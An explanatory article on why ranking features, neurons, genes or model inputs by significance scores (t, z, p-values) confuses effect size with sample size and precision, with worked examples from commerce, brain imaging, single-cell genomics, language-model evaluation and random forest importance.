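# Significance scores mistaken for effect sizes when ranking features, neurons or causes

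## How does a significance score differ from an effect size?

A significance score, such as a t, z or chi-square statistic or a p-value, measures the evidence that an effect is not zero. An effect size measures how large a difference, an association or a causal change is. Most analyses need both, but the difference between them matters when someone ranks hundreds or millions of candidates by importance. These candidates, or components, may be the input variables of a credit-scoring model, the words that separate one party's speeches from another's, units inside a neural network, or demographic cues in a prompt to a chatbot. Statistical software often prints a t statistic or a p-value beside each one, which makes it easy to sort by that number. But the number combines the size of the effect with the precision of its measurement, and precision improves with more data while the effect stays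 the same.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a shop shows half its online customers a new page and the other half the old one, then compares what they spend. The shop wants to know the difference in average spending across all the customers it might ever have. It can't observe that difference, so it estimates it from a sample, and a new sample would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error is the typical size of the error that sampling introduces. For the average of n independent observations with standard deviation σ (roughly, their typical distance from the average), the standard error is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

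A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the estimate. In a large sample, the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The 95% describes the procedure. As Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a valid procedure captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Any single interval either contains the true value or misses it.

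To test whether the effect is zero, the analyst divides the estimate by its standard error to get a test statistic, usually t, or z when the sample is large. For tables of counts, the analyst can use the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The analyst then converts the test statistic into a p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA Statement on p values*, define the p-value informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model normally includes the null hypothesis that there is no effect. A t of about 2 in a large sample gives a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a result significant.

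If 1,000 components have no effect, about 50 of them will still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the components declared significant, and an analyst can choose a cutoff that keeps it below, say, 5%. This limits false findings but doesn't measure how large the effects are. *Exploratory Statistical Analyses of Clinical and Biochemical Factors for Differentiated Thyroid Cancer* (2026) reports 195 tests on a Romanian cohort. Controlling the false discovery rate left 70 significant correlations, but only a limited subset of those were even moderate in size.

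### Measures of size

A raw effect is in the units of the outcome, such as one more euro per customer from the new page. Raw effects are easy to interpret but hard to compare across outcomes with different units. A standardised effect divides the raw effect by a standard deviation. The best known is Cohen's d. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) defines it for two independent groups as the difference between their means divided by the pooled standard deviation. If spending has a standard deviation of 20 euros in both groups, a difference of one euro gives a d of 0.05.

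AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen case from the other. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Psychologists call this the common-language effect size, and Lakens recommends it as easier to understand than d. If both groups follow normal curves with equal spread, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Not normal* (2026), a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, gives this conversion. A d of 0.05 becomes an AUROC of 0.514. If you guessed which of two customers saw the new page by always picking the bigger spender, you would be right 51.4% of the time.

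The true values of these measures do not depend on sample size, but estimates from small samples are noisy. Cohen's d is also biased slightly upward in samples below about 20, and Lakens advises correcting for this.

### From d to t

For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference in means is the pooled standard deviation times √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. Dividing the difference by this standard error gives

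t = d × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)).

Rearranging a formula in Lakens's primer gives t = d × √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)), where t is the significance score, d is the effect size, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The square root depends only on how many cases the analyst collected, and the smaller group limits it. Comparing 100 cases with a million multiplies d by about 10, as does comparing 200 with 200. With n cases in each group, the formula reduces to t = d × √(n/2).

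The table follows the shop's one-euro difference through three sample sizes, supposing for simplicity that the estimate lands on exactly 0.05 each time.

| Cases per group | d | t | p-value (two-sided) | 95% interval for d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.514 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.514 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ | 0.048 to 0.052 | 0.514 |

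With 200 customers per group, the shop would report that it had found nothing. With two million, the p-value is too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to represent, and many programs would print a zero. The customers behave the same way in all three rows, but the extra data narrows the range in the interval column. In the first row, the effect could plausibly be anything from a modest loss to a gain five times the estimate. In the last, the shop knows the effect to within a few cents.

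Ranking components by t can mislead when they have unequal amounts of data, because quadrupling the number of cases raises t as much as doubling the effect does.

### Why any non-zero effect becomes significant

The table is one instance of a general result, which Shalizi (2015) sets out in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*. The simplest case is a test of whether a mean, μ, equals zero. The sample mean differs from μ by an error of order σ/√n. Dividing the sample mean by its standard error therefore gives a test statistic of

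√n × μ/σ, plus a random term that stays about the same size however large n becomes.

Unless μ is exactly zero, the first part eventually outgrows the second, and the statistic goes to plus or minus infinity in proportion to √n. The analyst compares it with a curve that converges to the standard normal, so the p-value goes to zero. If μ is exactly zero, the first part vanishes and the p-value keeps varying between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size.

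The p-value also shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, n. The area under a normal curve beyond a point t shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2). Substituting √n × μ/σ for t gives exp(−nμ²/2σ²), which shrinks at a rate of μ²/2σ² per observation. For a mean of 0.05 standard deviations, that rate is 0.00125, so in a large sample every 1,840 or so additional observations divide the p-value by about ten. For a mean twice as large, about 460 observations are enough.

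This holds for other tests as well as the t-test. Statisticians call a test consistent if, as data accumulate, its false-alarm rate goes to zero and its chance of detecting a real signal goes to one. Shalizi points out that this requires the p-value to eventually fall below any given threshold whenever there is a signal. Any test worth using on large data therefore has this property, so switching to a more sophisticated test will not remove it.

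In a linear regression with several predictors, the standard error of a coefficient depends on the sample size, how much its predictor varies and how closely that predictor is correlated with the others. Two coefficients from the same data can have very different p-values because one was estimated more precisely. Shalizi advises reading a confidence interval beside every p-value, because the interval separates "tiny but almost certainly not zero" from "could be anything, just barely excluding zero". To measure how important a variable is to a prediction, Shalizi recommends changing the variable and seeing how far the model's prediction moves.

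### A warning since 1938

In 1938, the medical statistician Joseph Berkson complained that p-values from the chi-square test tended to come out small whenever the numbers in the data were large. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology, reprints the passage. Berkson reasoned that no real measurements follow a normal curve exactly, so with something like 200,000 observations, a test for normality will reject the curve every time. Because the analyst knows the result before collecting the data, Berkson called this "no test at all".

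In social data, an effect is hardly ever exactly zero. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022) describes what psychologists call the crud factor, in which so many background causes affect so many traits that two variables picked at random usually correlate a little. *Self-Report Measures of Procrastination Exhibit Inconsistent Concurrent Validity* reports that one researcher ran 990 analyses on a state survey of 57,000 people, and 92% came out significant. These relationships were stable, so they were not flukes, but they were small.

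*Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* (Spanos, 2023) describes several repairs that statisticians proposed over the following decades. Erich Lehmann suggested in 1958 that researchers demand smaller p-values from larger samples. I. J. Good proposed in 1982 that they convert every p-value to a standard sample of 100 by multiplying it by √(n/100), with a ceiling of 0.5. Good's correction does little for a ranking, because the factor grows only with the square root of n while the p-value shrinks exponentially. In the middle row of the table, with 40,000 customers in all, it multiplies the p-value by 20 and leaves it at about 0.00001. Jacob Cohen addressed the problem more directly by persuading many psychologists to report an effect size, either beside the p-value or in place of it. Spanos objects that an effect size computed from one sample is still a single uncertain result, and would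 instead ask how large a departure from zero the data support with a low chance of error. That is a fair objection to reporting an estimate of d alone, though in simple cases adding a confidence interval largely resolves it.

By the 2010s, samples on Berkson's scale were routine in research on internet commerce. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed large-sample papers in information systems, where studies often had well over 10,000 observations. They found that a considerable number supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient. A reader of such a paper might learn that a factor raises prices, but not whether it raises them by a cent or by half. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli demonstrated their remedies on more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay.

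The fifth of six principles in the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement is that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance. Wasserstein and Lazar explain that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and that a large effect can produce an unimpressive one if the data are few or noisy. Two identical estimates will have different p-values if their precision differs.

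People still mistake statistical significance for practical relevance. Lytsy and colleagues found this among the common errors when they reviewed 55 studies, published between 1963 and 2024, of how more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and teachers interpret statistical results. They found misunderstandings in every group, including among people with substantial statistical training. Showing effect estimates with confidence intervals reduced some of the mistakes, but error rates stayed high.

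### Can a sample be too large?

A larger sample can make a trivial effect significant, but on average it doesn't change the estimated effect size, only makes the estimate more precise. For the difference in weight between men and women, d averages about 0.59 whether the sample is 40 people or 400. Some journal reviewers have concluded that researchers should collect less data, reasoning that a significant effect in a large sample must be trivial. In *Samples Can't Be Too Large*, a November 2013 post on the methodology blog Data Colada, Simmons replied that anyone who suspects an effect is trivial can compute the effect size.

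Simmons added that the samples being criticized, of 50 or 60 people per group, were far too small to cause the problem. An 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.05 takes about 6,000 people per group. (That chance requires an expected t of about 2.8, which a d of 0.05 reaches at 6,272 per group.) The psychologist Simine Vazire agreed, in a post that Nussbaum quotes, and others replied that data cost money. Brain imaging researchers had a similar dispute. Yarkoni, in *Sixteen is not magic*, accepted Karl Friston's premise that large samples can turn up significant effects of no interest, but disputed his conclusion about how many people to scan.

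Brent Wilson, Christine Harris and John Wixted made a more careful case against very large samples in *Theoretical false positive psychology* (2022), which the Psychonomic Society's *The Goldilocks zone of sample size* summarises. They want the largest possible sample for measuring an effect but not for testing a theory, because many incidental features of an experiment can push its result slightly one way or the other. A false theory that predicts only the direction of an effect has about an even chance of being right about the direction. If the sample is so large that every slight push is significant, about half of the false theories tested will appear to succeed, compared with 2.5% if the effects were exactly zero and the threshold were the usual 0.05. Wilson, Harris and Wixted fear that science will fill up with replicable nuisance effects that are mistaken for discoveries, and they advise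 taking into account how likely the theory is to be true when choosing the sample size.

Their arithmetic is correct, but they assume that a significant result alone supports the theory. If a theorist had to predict an effect of at least a stated size, every extra observation would help, because the data would show more clearly whether the effect was that large. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (2020) quotes a compromise from Nick Brown, that a large sample is good for improving precision, "not to prove that cats equal dogs". The objection still holds in part, because a nuisance effect can be as big as a real one, and only a better design, not a larger sample or a better measure of size, can tell them apart. But the two camps agree about ranking more than they seem to, because putting components in order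 of size is measurement, and Wilson, Harris and Wixted want as much data for measurement as Simmons does.

### Terms from neural networks

Many recent rankings are of parts of neural networks, such as neurons and sparse features. A network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. In a language model, each neuron has an activation at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is a sparse feature, and researchers hope it will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as legal language or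 the city of Paris. To learn what a neuron or sparse feature does, researchers can ablate it, replacing its activation with zero or its average to see how the output changes. They can also steer with it, adding to its activation while the model runs to push the output towards politeness, for example. A t statistic, a d or an AUROC can describe how far a neuron's activation differs between two sets of texts. Ablation and steering measure an intervention effect, which is the change in the model's output after a specified edit, and a neuron that separates the texts well may have almost no intervention effect.

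## When does ranking by a test statistic give the wrong order?

For two groups, a t statistic is Cohen's d multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of cases in each group. If that factor is the same for every component, sorting by t gives the same order as sorting by d. The orders can differ when some components have more data than others. Even when they agree, d may not be the measure of effect size that the analyst needs.

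### When the order is safe

Suppose an analyst compares the activations of 1,000 neurons on 500 legal texts and 500 medical texts. Each neuron's t is its effect size d times √(500/2), or about 15.8, so ranking by t gives the same order as ranking by d. Sorting by p-value also gives that order. With unequal groups of 100 legal texts and 900 medical ones, the multiplier falls to about 9.5, but it is still the same for every neuron. This is exact for the ordinary t-test, which pools the standard deviations of the two groups. Welch's t-test, which keeps them separate, can change the ranks of a few neurons when the groups are unequal in size.

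More data does change how many components count as significant. The table gives the expected results at three sample sizes for 1,000 hypothetical components. Their true values of d are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so nearly all the effects are tiny.

| Cases per group | Components with p below 0.05 | Correlation between t and true d |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 80 | 0.45 |
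| 20,000 | about 700 | 0.98 |
| 2,000,000 | about 970 | 0.9998 |

The order is most accurate in the last row, because the sampling error that puts components in the wrong order is almost gone. But an analyst who counted the significant components in that row would conclude that almost everything matters.

Functional MRI, for example, tracks blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels, and scans every voxel the same number of times. Most studies find that a simple visual task activates only a small part of the brain. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes an experiment that scanned very few people but collected 100 runs from each. The map of active voxels was sparse when the researchers analyzed the usual five to ten runs, and it filled in steadily as they added more. With all the data, signal changes that followed the timing of the task appeared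 in over 95% of the brain, according to the abstract on *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, a project page of the US National Institute of Mental Health.

*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (2023) also found significant changes in nearly all regions, including some that neuroscientists don't expect to play any role. But the strongest responses were still in the expected places, such as the occipital lobe for visual tasks. Ranking by strength therefore distinguished the expected regions from the rest, which a list of significant regions could hardly have done.

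*Tetrix*, a 2026 pilot study that used a version of Tetris to study the brain, shows how closely t and effect size agree when n is the same everywhere. The study computed Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, from each voxel's t value. The resulting map closely resembled the map of test results, as it almost had to, because every voxel's data came from the same six people. This agreement doesn't make either map accurate. With so few people, some estimates of g were above 5, and strong effects were scattered across non-significant areas.

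### Four components in three different orders

A courier company tries four changes, each on a different route. On each route it makes half the deliveries the new way and half the old way, and compares how long they take.

| Change | Deliveries per group | Hours saved | Standard deviation | d | t | 95% interval for hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
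| B | 28,800 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.034 to 0.066 |
| C | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| D | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.56 to 2.36 |

Sorting by hours saved gives D, A, C, B. Sorting by d gives C, D, A, B, and sorting by t gives B, C, A, D.

B ranks first by t only because the company tried it on so many deliveries. It saves three minutes per delivery, a tenth of what A appears to save. If one component's d is k times another's, the component with the smaller d gets the larger t when it has more than k² times as much data. A's d is ten times B's, so B needed more than 100 times as much data as A, and it had 576 times as much.

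C comes first by d because deliveries on its route nearly always take the same time, so a saving of six minutes stands out. If you picked one delivery at random from each group on that route, the new method would be faster 76% of the time, compared with 64% for A. That makes C's effect the easiest to notice, but a company that wants to save its drivers' time should prefer A's half-hour to C's six minutes. When the components share a natural unit, dividing by the standard deviation can reorder them for reasons the analyst doesn't care about. Sorting by t can do the same, even when every component has the same n.

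D shows the opposite error, which comes from ranking by raw effect. It ranks first by hours saved, but it was tested on only five deliveries per group, and the interval runs from a loss of half an hour to a gain of more than two hours. If the company tried 1,000 changes that did nothing, each on five deliveries per group with the same standard deviation of an hour, about 77 would appear to save at least 0.9 hours by chance, and the best would appear to save about two hours. With 50 deliveries per group, almost certainly none would reach 0.9. A ranking by raw effect therefore tends to put components with very little data at the top and the bottom. Sorting by d doesn't help, because D's d is just as noisy as its raw effect.

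Noise also exaggerates the differences between components. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, a June 2026 analysis of many brain-imaging studies, models how the spread of estimated effects across the brain shrinks towards its true value as the sample grows. After correcting for the extra spread caused by noise, it found consistently small effects.

More data would fix the ranking by hours saved, but not the ranking by t. Suppose the company collects 100 times as many deliveries on every route and the estimates stay the same. The t statistics become 60 for B, 50 for C, 25 for A and 14 for D, so the order doesn't change. The interval for D is now 0.78 to 1.02 hours, so the company can be sure that D saves the most time, yet it still ranks last by t. This error comes from the unequal sample sizes and lasts as long as they stay unequal, whereas the error in the ranking by hours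 saved came from chance, which averages out with more data.

### Correlated predictors and tied p-values

The coefficients of a linear regression can have very different standard errors even though they all come from the same n cases. Each standard error is

σ / (√n × s × √(1 − R²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained, s is the standard deviation of the predictor, and R² is the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can account for.

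Suppose two predictors have the same coefficient and the same s. The first is unrelated to the other predictors and has a t of 5. The second has a correlation of 0.9 with a third predictor, so its R² is at least 0.81. Its standard error is then at least 2.3 times the first's, and its t is at most 2.2. It would rank well below the first, although the model gives both the same effect per unit. More data would multiply both t statistics by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

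A predictor that varies more also gets a larger t for the same coefficient. It accounts for more of the differences in the outcome too, which is what some analysts want to know. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* therefore goes a little too far when it argues that a bigger variance doesn't make a variable more important "in any interesting sense". Those analysts can multiply the coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation, s. Unlike t, this product leaves out n and R².

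Sorting by p-value can also create ties that sorting by t avoids. Many programs round a two-sided p-value to zero once t passes about 38. In the shop example, with two million customers per group, this happens to every component with a d above about 0.04, so an effect of 0.04 ties with an effect of 2. The software then usually leaves the tied components in their original file order. Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, had this problem with gene data and changed their software to return the test statistic as well. Computing the logarithm of the p-value directly also prevents these ties.

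### Repeated observations

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent observations, which in many datasets is far smaller than the number of rows. For example, the tokens in one document share an author and a subject, and a chatbot's ten answers to the same question will be much alike. Treating such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

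The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out the standard correction in 1965:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

n is the total number of observations, and m is the number in each cluster, such as a document or a prompt. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. The denominator is the design effect, and a standard error that ignores clustering is too small by a factor of its square root. If clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average size for m as a reasonable approximation.

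If ρ is 0, the effective sample size is n. If ρ is 1, all observations in a cluster are the same, so the effective sample size is the number of clusters and, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, there is no advantage in measuring more than one member of each cluster.

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 tokens, 100 from each of 100 documents, and the correlation between tokens in the same document, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the effective sample size is about 917. A t of 5 computed as if all 10,000 tokens were independent should be about 1.5. If the analyst takes 1,000 tokens from each document instead, the total rises to 100,000 but the effective sample size rises only to 991. With 100 documents it can't exceed 1,000, because each document adds at most 1/ρ, or 10, to it. Taking 100 tokens from each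 of 1,000 documents would raise it to about 9,170.

In trials that randomise whole groups of people, most intraclass correlations (ρ) are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Repeated answers from a language model can be much more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. On the 150 questions where about half the answers were right, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under their statistical model, no number of repeats would give more information than two independent judgments.

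Different questions can form clusters too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors of three language-model benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates each maths question into several languages. The first three rows below show the approximate values of ρ and the effective sample sizes, derived from Miller's ratios using Kish's formula. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when chatbots mention individual people, reports its own figures. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

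| Data | Observations | Clusters | ρ | Effective sample size | Naive standard error too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.09 | 2,900 | 1.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.28 | 710 | 1.9 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.54 | 1,030 | 3.1 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 120 | 0.26 | 407 | 2.4 |
| *GYROval* | 6,750 | 225 | near 1 | about 225 | 5.5 |

The same problem affects measurements inside neural networks, where one prompt can supply hundreds of rows of data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the text generated from them as one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold, and so t more than tenfold.

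If every component has the same clusters and the same ρ, overstating n multiplies every t by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The order can change when ρ varies, and among words or sparse features it can vary a lot. A character's name appears often in one novel and never in the next, while "the" is about equally common in both. Suppose two components tie with a naive t of 6 on the 10,000 tokens from 100 documents. If ρ is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their corrected t values are 4.3 and 0.8.

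The correction applies when each cluster falls entirely in one group, as when some prompts are in English and others in Lithuanian. If the analyst instead compares several models on the same prompts, a hard prompt is hard for all of them, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between them. Clustering by prompt makes these comparisons more precise, so *Who Gets Named* leaves out the correction when it compares models.

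### A measured case from genomics

Biologists have measured how much this mistake can distort a ranking. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of cells, which often come from only a few animals or patients. Researchers rank the genes by the statistical significance of the difference in their activity between, say, injured and healthy mice. Cells from the same mouse tend to be alike, so each mouse is a cluster.

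Squair and colleagues compared fourteen methods of ranking genes from single-cell data. They used eighteen datasets for which laboratories had also sequenced the same kind of cells in bulk after the same treatment, and measured how much the top of each single-cell list overlapped with the top of the bulk list. The six best methods all added up the cells from each animal or patient before testing, which biologists call a pseudobulk analysis. The methods that compared individual cells did worse. The six best methods lost their advantage when Squair and colleagues applied them to individual cells or to totals from randomly mixed groups of cells, so the advantage had come from keeping each animal's or patient's cells together, not from better formulas.

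The single-cell methods consistently erred towards highly active genes, because they underestimated the variation between animals most for those genes. In one dataset, a laboratory had added the same amounts of synthetic RNA to the wells that held the cells, so there was no difference to find. The single-cell methods still reported many of the more abundant synthetic molecules as different.

When Squair and colleagues simulated data with no difference between the groups, these methods reported hundreds of affected genes. Adding cells made the problem worse and adding animals reduced it, as Kish's formula would predict. The researchers also split untreated samples of real blood cells into two groups at random, and the methods again reported hundreds of affected genes.

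Finally, they tested nineteen genes that only one of two methods had picked, using mice with spinal cord injuries. A separate laboratory technique confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk method, but only three of the thirteen from the most widely used single-cell test. Nineteen genes is a small sample, but other studies support the result. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* (2022) compared eighteen methods and also found that naive methods produce many false positives and that pseudobulk methods work best. *edgeR v4* (2025), which presents a new version of a standard genetics package, describes accounting for variation between samples as crucial.

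This is strong evidence that a wrong standard error gives a wrong order, but it is not evidence against ranking by significance in general. Squair and colleagues ranked genes by significance throughout, including in the bulk data they used as their reference, and did not test whether ranking by effect size would have been better.

### The case for test statistics

At the courier company, ranking by t improved on both measures of size in one way, by putting D last. An analyst with no prior expectation about an effect can treat t as a measure of confidence in the effect's direction. For such an analyst, the chance that the change saves time is about 90% for D, 99% for A, and over 99.99% for B and C.

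Ranking by a test statistic is right for some purposes. A biologist who must spend months studying each gene may care more about whether an effect is real than how large it is, because a small but certain effect can still show how a disease works. *Analysing time course microarray data using Bioconductor*, a tutorial on gene-activity data, argues for sorting genes by an F statistic, the equivalent of t for several conditions, because F accounts for variability and reproducibility as well as the size of the change. Test statistics also have no units, so an analyst can use them to compare a difference in euros with a difference in hours.

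This protection against noise is weaker when samples are small, because t is calculated from an estimated standard deviation. With three cases per group and normally distributed data, the estimate will be less than half the true value about 9% of the time, which makes t more than twice what the true standard deviation would give. In a study of 10,000 genes, this happens to about 900 of them, and many will rank near the top.

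*The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (2008) compared lists of genes from microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once, across laboratories and types of chip. Lists based only on the p-value from a simple t-test tended to disagree, especially short ones. The lists agreed better when the researchers first dropped genes with a high p-value, using a loose cutoff, and then ranked the rest by fold change, the ratio of a gene's activity in one condition to its activity in the other. A ranking that changes from one laboratory to the next isn't much use, but agreement doesn't prove that a list is right, since the laboratories could all share the same bias.

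In large samples, nearly every component passes the test. A t of 6 already puts the direction of an effect beyond reasonable doubt, so a t of 60 wouldn't change anyone's decision. Above that level, ranking by t only sorts components by a mixture of effect size and precision. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* interprets a small p-value as a sign that the analyst either had enough data to detect the effect or was very unlucky. It leaves open whether a small p-value ever supports a conclusion that a confidence interval wouldn't.

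So noise is a good reason to use a test statistic as a cutoff, but a much weaker reason to sort by it. The developers of AFNI, a software package for brain imaging, recommend colouring brain maps by the estimated size of each effect and using the test statistic to set the threshold for which regions to highlight. A cutoff doesn't remove all the noise. If A and D had both just passed it, D's estimate would still be less reliable, and an analyst would need to pull it further towards zero than A's before comparing them.

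## What goes wrong when input variables are ranked by significance?

A lender whose model predicts loan defaults from fifty facts about each applicant will want to know which facts the model relies on. Much of the software for this labels a test statistic "importance". The harm this does depends on the model, and is worst for random forests, where the statistic is calculated with the wrong units as its sample.

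### A test that counts trees

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, and the rest are its out-of-bag cases. Permutation importance uses these to measure how much the forest relies on a variable such as income. Each tree predicts its out-of-bag cases twice, once with the real income values and once after the software has shuffled those values among the cases, which breaks any link between income and default. If the tree's accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, income has an importance of 0.06 in that tree. The average importance over all the trees is a raw effect, in units of accuracy.

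Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, and Adele Cutler proposed a test of whether this average is zero:

z = mean importance / (standard deviation across trees / √number of trees).

This is calculated like an ordinary test statistic, except that the sample size is the number of trees rather than the number of cases. The analyst decides how many trees to grow, and every tree comes from the same data. If 100 trees give a z of 1, then 10,000 trees will give a z of about 10, even with no new loans in the data.

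In *Danger*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) simulated datasets of 100, 200 or 500 cases with five predictors, of which only one affected the outcome. That predictor had two categories, and the chance of the outcome was 0.5 + ρ in one and 0.5 − ρ in the other, with ρ running from 0 to 0.5. They grew forests of 100, 200 or 500 trees and repeated each combination 1,000 times to see how often the test detected the relevant predictor. The detection rate rose with ρ, as it should, but it also rose with the number of trees and fell as the sample grew. With many cases and few trees, the test never detected the predictor, however strong its effect was.

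A test statistic normally grows with the sample, but in the simulation z fell as the sample grew. The number of cases isn't in the formula for z, so it can affect z only through the mean importance and the standard deviation across trees. Both rose with the sample size, but the standard deviation rose more. Strobl and Zeileis attribute its rise to the larger out-of-bag samples, in which shuffling can change more predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because each tree's importance is a proportion, and proportions usually vary less when they come from more cases. The effect of the number of trees follows from the formula and applies to any forest, but the fall with sample size was simulated with a 2007 version of one package and may not occur in other versions.

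The test also has an unclear null hypothesis. Shuffling income breaks its links with education and age as well as its link with default. A significant z could therefore mean that income is related to default, or only that it is related to other predictors of default. *Conditional Permutation Importance* (Debeer, Hothorn and Strobl, 2025) provides software for a version that addresses this by shuffling a variable only among cases with similar values of the correlated predictors.

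### What scaling does to the order

Every variable in a forest has the same number of trees, so growing more of them multiplies every z by the same factor and leaves the order alone. The order can still be wrong, because z divides each variable's importance by a different standard deviation. Suppose a variable appears in a share q of the trees, and shuffling it costs each of those trees v in accuracy and the others nothing. Its mean importance is qv and its standard deviation is v√(q(1 − q)), so

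z = √(number of trees) × √(q / (1 − q)).

The effect size, v, has cancelled out, so two variables that each appear in half of 500 trees both get a z of 22, even if shuffling one lowers accuracy by ten percentage points and shuffling the other lowers it by one. Real forests are less extreme, because importance varies among the trees that use a variable and strong variables appear in more trees.

In a 2010 mailing list exchange, a user of the R package randomForest posted raw and scaled importance scores for six predictors. Scaling changed the order of only two. Shuffling one of them raised the squared error by 1.39 and shuffling the other raised it by 1.22, but the second had the larger z, 17.04 against 16.97. Scaling also reduced the ratio of the highest score to the lowest from 2.3 to 1.8.

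The package's maintainer, Liaw (2010), defended the scaled version in *randomForest*, telling the user that Breiman had found it greatly reduces a bias between predictors with different numbers of possible splits. The bias is real, since a tree has more chances to find a split that looks good by chance in a variable with hundreds of values than in one with two. But Strobl and Zeileis cite earlier work that dealt with it instead by giving each tree a subsample drawn without replacement.

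The randomForest package still scales importance scores by default, according to R Documentation's *Extract variable importance measure*, the manual page for version 4.7-1.1, which puts "standard errors" in quotation marks. A faster package, ranger, does not, according to Wright's (2024) manual for version 0.17.0, *A Fast Implementation of Random Forests*. Boruta, a package that separates relevant from irrelevant variables, does scale by default, as Quantargo's *ranger Random Forest importance adapters* explains. The number of trees distorts Boruta's results less, because Boruta compares each variable with shuffled copies of the variables in the same forest.

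In *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015) conclude that the Breiman–Cutler test has "alarming statistical properties" and that nobody should use it. They propose a replacement for data with thousands of variables, most of them irrelevant. An irrelevant variable's importance varies randomly around zero, so they use the negative scores and their mirror images above zero to estimate the distribution expected from chance alone. A variable's p-value is the share of this distribution above its importance. An older method by Altmann and colleagues shuffles the outcome and regrows the forest, usually 50 to 100 times.

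Altmann's method and the mirror method can both supply a cutoff, but their p-values are unsuitable for ranking because strong variables can tie. With 100 repeats, the smallest p-value that ranger can return for Altmann's method is 1/101, so all the strong variables may get that value. The mirror method gives a p-value of zero to every variable that scores above the highest mirrored value.

### The t statistic in regression tools

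For linear models, the R package caret defines importance as the absolute value of each coefficient's t statistic, according to R Documentation's *Calculation of variable importance for regression and classification models*. TIBCO's Spotfire, a data-analysis program, does the same, as the company explains in *For a linear regression model in Spotfire, how is the Variable Importance statistic calculated?*

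This is easier to defend than the forest's z. In a linear regression with n cases and k predictors, removing one predictor and refitting the model lowers R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, by exactly

t² × (1 − R²) / (n − k − 1).

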